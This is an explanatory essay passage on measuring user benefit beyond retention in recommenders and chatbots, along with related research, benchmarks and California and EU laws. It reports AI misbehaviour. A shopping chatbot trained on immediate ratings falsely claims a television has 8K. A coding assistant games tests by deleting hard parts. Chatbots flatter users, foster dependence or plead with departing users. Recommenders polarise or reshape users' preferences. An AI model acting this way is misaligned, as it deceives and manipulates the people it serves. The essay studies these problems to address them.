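Meta has tested a question closer to retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and checked whether these helped predict who would come back to watch videos the next day. They did the same for two more familiar questions.

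| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Past behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus Retentive Relevance | 83.0% |

Meta then trained a simple model to estimate p, the chance that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The ranking changes only when the model is fairly confident:

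- if p is above 0.76, new score = old score + α
- if p is below 0.38, new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

Here α and β are positive numbers that the engineers tune. The fixed bonus is a useful precaution, because a video that has passed 0.76 gains nothing from a higher prediction. The penalty is less reliable, because Meta set its threshold so that only about 60% of the videos below it deserved a negative answer.

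In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. There were clearer drops in reported content (about 1.4%) and "not interested" feedback (2.6%), so people were probably seeing fewer videos they disliked.

However, the case for this question rests on how well it predicts next-day retention, so it shares part of retention's problem. Someone who opens the app compulsively, or who has just watched a video that stops before the ending, can honestly answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question is closer to what we want to know, but it added nothing to the prediction. That may be because it's so easy to say yes to, or because people's opinion of a video has little to do with whether they open the app tomorrow. If the second is right, a company that picks its survey by how well it predicts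 retention will discard the more useful question.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-run value to users.

### Separating lasting value from passing urges

Agarwal and colleagues keep return visits as the signal but pay attention to when they happen. In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, partly through an urge for more and partly because the visit was worthwhile. In simplified form:

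visit rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

Here μ is how often the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since the past visit. On average, a visit leads directly to a₁ extra visits through the urge it creates and a₂ through its lasting value. b₁ and b₂ set how quickly each effect fades. Under the model's assumption that urges fade faster, b₁ is larger than b₂.

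Suppose Lena has a gripping session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) and Ruth has a useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). If we measure time in days and use the fading rates from the researchers' simulations, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, the sessions raise their visit rates by:

| Time since the session | Lena (gripping) | Ruth (useful) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just after | 1.70 a day | 0.80 a day |
| 12 hours | 0.28 a day | 0.30 a day |
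| 1 day | 0.07 a day | 0.15 a day |
| 2 days | 0.01 a day | 0.05 a day |
| Total extra visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A company that counted visits would value the two sessions equally, because the difference shows up only in the timing. A company that rewarded short return times would prefer Lena's.

To use this in a recommender, the system describes each video with a list of numbers and learns two matching lists for each user. One represents what tempts the user and the other what the user values. The system looks for the lists and fading rates that best explain how soon the user came back after watching different videos. It then ranks videos using only the list that represents what the user values.

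Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two lists if urges and value fade at different rates and the videos in each session don't depend on when the user visited before. The second condition is hard to meet when a recommender learns from return visits, because it changes its feed in response to them.

The researchers tested the method only on data that they had simulated from the same model. Ranking by estimated value gave the simulated user as much value as possible. Ranking by value and temptation together gave little more than half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. The method therefore works if its assumptions are true, but we don't know whether they are. It may also need a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten sessions a day. A platform could pool data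 from similar users, as the researchers suggest, but it would have to assume that those users have the same tastes.

The most doubtful assumption is that urges fade quickly. The phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can last for weeks, and the model would count a lasting habit as lasting value. In the simulations, the method could not separate urges from value when both faded at the same rate. A platform could also game the method with delayed prompts, such as an email three days after each gripping session.

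Even a correct model could do harm if the company used it for the wrong goal. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform trying to maximise daily users might do so by keeping urges strong enough to bring people back.

### Whether the user finished the task

The developer of an assistant can try to measure whether users did what they came to do. Software can check some tasks, for example by running the code the assistant wrote. For others, the developer has to ask the user or infer the answer from the conversation.

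Users' comments are often little help. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, found that when a conversation goes wrong, users often don't explain what a good answer would have looked like. Some participants knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the chatbot understood. Satisfaction can also be predicted from behaviour, as platforms do with videos. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) does this for AI overviews, the summaries that search engines show with their results, using logs from people who had also rated the overviews.

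*Learning through Discernment* (2026), on a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting users' verdicts only when those users can check the result, and ignoring reactions whose meaning is unclear. The paper also suggests learning from actions, such as purchases, returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations. People may thank an assistant that has failed them out of politeness, but they won't buy a product for that reason. A return can also reveal a problem that the buyer couldn't have seen during the conversation. It is still unknown whether this approach works over a long period.

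Task completion is harder to game when something outside the conversation confirms it. If the developer counts a task as complete when the user stops replying, users who give up count as satisfied, as they would have in Bing's count of queries per session. If a repeated request counts as failure, training could make the assistant sound so certain that users don't ask again. Even an outside check can fail if the assistant can change it. For example, a coding assistant could pass a test by deleting the difficult part of the test.

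Task completion also leaves out much of what people use chatbots for. A lonely person chatting at night has no task to finish, and a completed spreadsheet isn't what a user wanted if she hoped to learn to write the formulas herself.

### Ratings given after the consequences

People usually rate an assistant before they know how its advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives the assistant an incentive to influence what users expect to happen, since their ratings depend on it. For example, if Tom needs an 8K television and a shopping chatbot falsely says that a cheap model has 8K, he'll be happy until he plugs it in and finds that it doesn't.

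Their solution, *hindsight simulation*, delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. The chatbot advises a customer played by another language model.
2. The simulated customer chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. The customer learns how the choice turned out, for example whether the television really has 8K.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and says which service was better.
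5. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences.

The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer pays.

Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit separately. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails their requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800, a customer who needs 8K and pays $1,000 for another model scores 0.8. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings instead, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero.

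Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
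| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This is strong evidence for waiting before collecting ratings, at least in shopping, where a product either meets the requirement or doesn't.

A chatbot could still mislead customers about anything the simulation leaves out. If customers learn whether a television has 8K but not how long it lasts, training doesn't reward the chatbot for being honest about durability. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot could also avoid bad ratings by talking them out of buying. The second chatbot can't have relied mainly on this, because its customers would then have scored close to 0.

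Data on the real consequences of a conversation is harder to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again when they receive an email that resembles it, such as a hotel booking after a chat about travel. In a two-week trial with eight people, BITE recorded 182 conversations and got both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

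People changed their trust rating in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. But this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Trust was the only one of five ratings to change significantly, and only barely (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, there's about a 23% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The surveys may also have changed people's opinions, since one participant said they had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

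Participants in the trial earned between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings. BITE worked only in Chrome with Gmail and missed conversations on phones. It also has to read people's conversations and emails, which many users wouldn't accept, although it keeps their browsing history on the device unless they agree to share it.

### Measuring wellbeing

Delaying the rating helps when time reveals a mistake, but long-term satisfaction can also rise with dependence. A user who talks to a companion chatbot every night and stops calling her friends may rate it more highly after six months because she has little else. Flattery also raises ratings, and waiting may not correct this, since a user who didn't call his brother may never find out what would have happened if he had.

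Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* to measure wellbeing itself. They want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode "optimized for long-term well-being". The developer would track outcomes over days or weeks, such as whether people regretted a decision, made progress towards their goals or ended up with more accurate beliefs. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

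One objection is that the company would be deciding what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues respond that users would choose the mode, the assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and users could always overrule it. This partly answers the objection, but the company would still choose which outcomes to measure.

Training is the harder problem, because if Ruth reports feeling better after a month, it's hard to tell which conversation helped, just as Spotify can't easily tell which recommendation kept a subscriber. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as immediate approval. They argue for a research programme but don't test such an assistant.

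Evidence from feeds suggests wellbeing would be hard to use even for choosing between finished versions. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a major ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the change and those who had gone without it for six months.

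Chatbot trials have had the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, none of the assigned versions or conversation types had a significant effect on the measured outcomes. A developer therefore couldn't have used those outcomes to choose a version or conversation type.

These results don't prove that the changes were harmless, because averages can hide large effects on a few people, and experiments on individuals miss effects that spread through friends or publishers. Narrower questions work better than questions about general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2%, although general wellbeing didn't change.

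Wellbeing is hard to shift, so a wellbeing survey is hard to game quickly. But a system trained on the survey for long enough could learn to influence the answers. A chatbot might praise a user's progress just before the survey, or gradually persuade them to expect less from life. The average score would also rise if the unhappiest users left and stopped answering.

### How the signals compare

No public test appears to have compared all these signals directly, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence and arguments above.

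| Signal | Delay | Cost | Coverage | Ease of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item surveys, with predictions for the rest | Seconds | Low, but interrupts users | Every item, almost entirely through predictions | Fairly easy, through prediction errors or the choice of question |
| Retentive Relevance | Seconds | Low, but interrupts users | Every item, almost entirely through predictions | Fairly easy, since habits and cliffhangers also raise it |
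| Timing of return visits | Days to weeks | No surveys, but a great deal of data | Users with a long history | Easy, with delayed prompts or lasting habits |
| Task completion | Seconds to weeks | Low if software can check the result | Tasks with a clear end | Hard with an independent check, easy if silence counts as success |
| Simulated hindsight | No real waiting | Computing time | Decisions with outcomes that a model can simulate | Hard for the outcomes it reveals, easy for the rest |
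| Later ratings from real users | About two days in the BITE trial | About $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings in that trial | Few conversations, and only with consent | Harder, unless flattery or dependence lasts |
| Wellbeing surveys | Weeks to months | Thousands of answers per comparison | A user's whole experience, but not single replies | Hard in the short run, possible over longer periods |

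## Safeguards when retention stays in use

None of these signals is cheap and reliable enough to replace retention, and a company that sells subscriptions will always want to know how many people renew. It's more realistic to keep retention as a reward and make it harder to raise without helping users.

### Measuring retention when leaving is easy

If some people stay only because leaving is difficult, a company can make leaving easier for a random group and see who leaves. For example, it could give 1% of subscribers one-click cancellation and a reminder before each renewal, in case they have forgotten that they are paying.

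Suppose a company does this with 10,000 subscribers and compares them with 10,000 others who keep the normal process. Three months after people cancel, it asks them whether they wish they had stayed.

| | Normal process | Easy process | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled | 400 | 700 | 300 |
| Wish they had stayed | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Glad they left | 360 | 600 | 240 |

Retention is 96% with the normal process and 93% with the easy one. Obstacles or forgetfulness would have kept the 300 extra leavers, and 240 of them are glad they left. If most had regretted leaving, the normal process might have been helping them, for instance by pointing out a cheaper plan. An ordinary exit survey can't show how these extra leavers feel, because it reaches only people who left despite the obstacles. The calculation holds only if everyone answers, and if anyone who would get through the normal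 process would also leave through the easy one.

The company could then judge new features by their effect on retention in the easy-exit group. A more confusing cancellation page would not raise retention in that group. If the group is 1% of subscribers, the company loses about 0.03% of its subscribers to the extra cancellations.

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*. They randomly offered readers of a European newspaper trial subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically. Roughly a quarter to a third fewer readers took the trial when it renewed automatically, so an easy exit can attract customers as well as lose them. But the experiment changed what happened if readers did nothing, not how many screens they had to click through to cancel. The table's follow-up of the extra people who leave appears to be only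 a proposal.

For a free app, the main obstacle to leaving may be habit. Researchers can weaken the habit by paying a random group to stop for a few weeks, then letting them choose whether to return. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Most came back, but several weeks later they were still spending about 22% less time in the Facebook app than the control group.

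A return after a month away is better evidence of value than a return the next morning. It still isn't conclusive, because people who took a month off Facebook may have returned because their friends had stayed. For companion chatbots, a break could also distress someone who relies on the conversations, so researchers would need volunteers and some support for them. No developer appears to have published a test of whether users return to an assistant after such a break.

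In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a much milder kind of break in ChatGPT, using a pop-up in long sessions to ask users whether it's a good time to stop. Users can click one button to keep chatting or another that reads "This was helpful". The reminder doesn't measure anything by itself, but OpenAI could show it to a random half of users and check whether those who stopped earlier came back as often and whether they were glad they had stopped.

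Anyone can check how hard a service is to cancel by subscribing, trying to cancel and counting the clicks. To verify the retention figures, an auditor would need the company's cancellation records and proof that it assigned people at random. Regulators could demand both in a settlement. Card networks could provide an independent check on paid services, because their records show when payments stop.

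### Limiting what the system may change

Making it easy to leave doesn't protect users if the system has changed what they want. Several simulations show how a recommender can benefit from changing users' preferences.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) had a recommender learn by trial and error which political posts to show simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked more reliably on partisan posts.

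A system can end up doing this without planning ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike trained several copies of a simulated recommender to predict only the next click. An outer process periodically replaced the worst copies with versions of the best. This selection favoured copies that had changed their users in ways that made clicks easier to predict. A launch gate could also favour versions that change their users, since it compares versions after each has had weeks to influence its own users.

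Krueger and colleagues propose repeatedly moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy benefits from the changes it caused. A company could rotate versions in its A/B tests in the same way, but the tests would miss slow effects, including good ones. Holdouts are meant to catch those effects, so a company would probably need both kinds of test.

Other researchers change the objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences. They penalised recommenders for shifts that strayed too far from a baseline they considered safe. In simulation, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative shifts and still got engagement.

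*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method in which the designer marks part of the world, such as the user's preferences, as "delicate". Training then ignores any benefit an action brings by changing that part, instead of penalising the change.

Suppose a recommender picks one video for Lena today and another tomorrow, and scores each by the chance that it brings her back. Lena likes cooking videos. An angry political video would appeal to her less today, but watching it would make her want more videos like it.

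| Today's video | Score today | Tomorrow, with her new taste | Ordinary total | Tomorrow, if her taste hadn't changed | Total ignoring the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Angry politics | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

An ordinary recommender picks the political video. One that ignores gains made through Lena's new taste picks cooking.

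A large enough penalty can also work. If the political video shifts her taste by 0.4 on some scale and the penalty has weight w, the video's total is 1.40 − 0.4w, which falls below 1.20 only when w is above 0.5. The penalty would also discourage changes that people welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz, unless the baseline allows for them.

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective removes the recommender's incentive to change Lena's taste, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. If the political video scored 0.65 today, its total would be 1.25 even when the recommender ignores the change in her taste. The recommender would choose it, and her taste would change anyway. The method also needs an estimate of what Lena would have done tomorrow with her old taste, which nobody can observe.

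Retention adds a further problem because every return depends on something in the user's mind. If Lena comes back because yesterday's recipe worked, the first visit changed her too. A designer who told the system to ignore all such changes would exclude the best reason for returning along with the worst. The designer would have to let the system benefit from trust it had earned but not from compulsion or loneliness, and a company can't easily tell these apart in its data.

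The researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users changed, so the simulations are good evidence that the incentive can exist, but not of how strongly it affects real feeds or chatbots. This safeguard is also the hardest to check from outside, because an auditor would need the training objective and the model of user preferences. Test accounts can record what a feed shows, but not how it changes a real user's preferences. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, which could help them study those changes.

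### Testing chatbots for retention-seeking

A chatbot's replies are much easier to inspect than its training objective. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including one labelled "user retention". The prompts in that category are written as messages from people seeking friendship or emotional support. In one, the user describes a terrible day, says nobody is around to talk to, and asks the chatbot to chat for a bit.

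Three language models judged whether each reply tried to foster a sense of friendship. On average across the 14 models tested, 77% of replies did, with a range from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current chatbots.

The judges were fairly reliable, matching human labels in this category 81% to 88% of the time. The bigger problem is that the behavior they were judging doesn't always match attempts to keep people talking. If someone says they could use a friend, a warm reply may be what they need, and it can still encourage them to ring their sister. A chatbot can also try to keep people without mentioning friendship. The line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" held people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but DarkBench has no prompts in which a satisfied user tries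 to leave.

A better test would look for behaviour that makes a return more likely without making the answer more useful:

| Behaviour | Possible test |
| --- | --- |
| Prolonging a finished conversation | Ask a question with a short, complete answer and count unrequested offers to continue |
| Hiding uncertainty so that users don't try a rival | Ask questions that nobody can answer and count admissions of not knowing |
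| Steering users to a paid plan | Request a feature that the free version lacks but a rival offers free |
| Favouring the developer's own products | Ask for an app that needs a language model and see which one the chatbot builds in |
| Teaching less than it could | Give students a lesson, then a new problem to solve alone |

DarkBench covers some related behaviour under other headings, such as flattery and bias towards the developer's brand. But even a full set of tests would not show why a chatbot behaves this way. A developer could compare replies from before and after training, and could also run the tests on the versions that its launch gate rejects. If the accepted versions prolonged conversations more than the rejected ones, the gate would probably be selecting for that behaviour.

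A newer benchmark comes closer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test nine requirements, one of which forbids "engagement hooks". These are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. The 969 opening messages come from real conversations with ChatGPT or are rewritten versions of real messages. For each message, the benchmark checks only the requirements that at least one older model had broken. The best current models do much better than their predecessors:

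| Model | Checks failed |
| --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

The checks cover situations where older models went wrong, so Grok-4.7 would presumably fail less often in ordinary conversations. The totals also mix hooks with other faults, so a low total is weak evidence that a model doesn't use hooks. Grok-4.7 has the lowest total, but it still fails 53.1% of checks on whether it discloses being an AI to someone who treats it as a person.

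Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, so developers could have trained on them. To guard against this, the researchers kept 229 longer conversations private. On these, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, failed more checks (20.1% and 24.0%) but again did best, so the improvement seems to be real. Extra reasoning time made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's results, which suggests that the failures don't come from too little reasoning.

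*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond as a user grows more attached. A language model plays one of four people, such as a recently widowed retiree, for up to 12 turns. In some conversations, this simulated user treats the chatbot as increasingly human, grows more attached to it or hands over more decisions, and in others it does all three. According to the main judge, also a language model, six of the eight chatbots reinforced attachment significantly more when the user did all three than in ordinary conversations.

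A second judge reached the opposite conclusion from the first on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those the two disagreed about the direction of the effect. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which many researchers would consider good, but most of that agreement was about which chatbots were worse than others. Within a single chatbot, the average correlation was only 0.47. This is a problem for developers, who need to know before a release whether their own model has got worse.

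Outsiders with access to the models can run all these tests, but they may not be testing what users get, because a consumer app adds hidden instructions and often a memory of past conversations. None of the tests measures whether real people come back.

### Developers' own rules

Some developers have written rules against this behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The section is meant to discourage replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI also tells its models not to treat the company's revenue as a goal in itself.

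Anthropic writes in its constitution that Claude should "not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". Anthropic accepts some reliance, for example when someone has Claude write code they couldn't write themselves, as long as the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard is sensible, but retention data can't show whether a model meets it.

These rules govern what the model does, but the company can still choose between models by how often people return. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update. A rule for release decisions would address the problem more directly. For example, a company could commit never to count a rise in return visits in a new version's favour unless an independent measure of benefit also rose.

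Researchers can compare a chatbot's replies with its developer's published rules, but they can't see which metrics the developer used to decide on a release unless it publishes them or gives an auditor access to its launch records.

### Chatbot laws in California

According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of the state's 2025 companion chatbot law would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final version, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), dropped this requirement. To limit long sessions, it required only that operators remind users they knew were minors to take a break at least every three hours.

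A stricter law replaced the rules for minors in September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery, simulated romantic interest, claims to be conscious and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

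By default, operators must also turn off notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must turn off memory of past conversations too, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with some exceptions such as customer service bots, so it could cover general assistants. It doesn't forbid operators from using retention as a target, but it may limit this in practice because they can use children's personal information from the chatbot only for a few purposes, such as providing the service or keeping it safe. Training a model with data on which replies bring children back arguably goes beyond those purposes, though an operator could claim that it is part of maintaining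 the service.

Independent auditors will check compliance. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the first audits are due by January 2029, or before launch for later chatbots, and then every two years. Operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many smaller companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm.

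California also passed a law that bars certain platforms from offering features such as autoplay and recommended content to users under 16. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* predicts legal challenges, since trade groups argue that a state can't restrict speech simply by calling it addictive. Another new law creates a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit.

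Adults get little from these rules. A chatbot can still plead with a 30-year-old who says goodbye.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover adults too. The Commission presented it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council must now discuss it, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Its terms could still change.

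Under the proposal, users could switch off autoplay, endless feeds, streaks, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and features that simulate personal relationships. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that this right would apply when a company intends a design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. The proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", but a company that has tested and refined a feature to increase time spent will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the effect. The company's A/B test records could therefore become evidence against it. This would help regulators, but it might also discourage companies from testing for harm or keeping the results.

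The subscription rules go further than the failed American click-to-cancel rule in some ways. A free trial would become a paid plan only if the customer expressly agreed. Companies would have to send reminders before many automatic renewals and provide a clearly visible way to cancel, and they couldn't repeatedly ask customers to reconsider. Amazon's Iliad process would probably have broken that last rule.

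For minors, a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would govern addictive design in social networks, AI companions and general chatbots. Several authorities would divide enforcement, so one social network could face three sets of supervisors for closely related conduct. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate directly and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

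Some members of the European Parliament object that adults would get only the option to turn addictive features off. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democrats want these features to stay off until a user turns them on. Hardly any teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which suggests that the default matters a lot. Regulators could measure how much it matters by requiring a platform to start a random group of adults with addictive features off, then recording how many turned them on and how often everyone came back.
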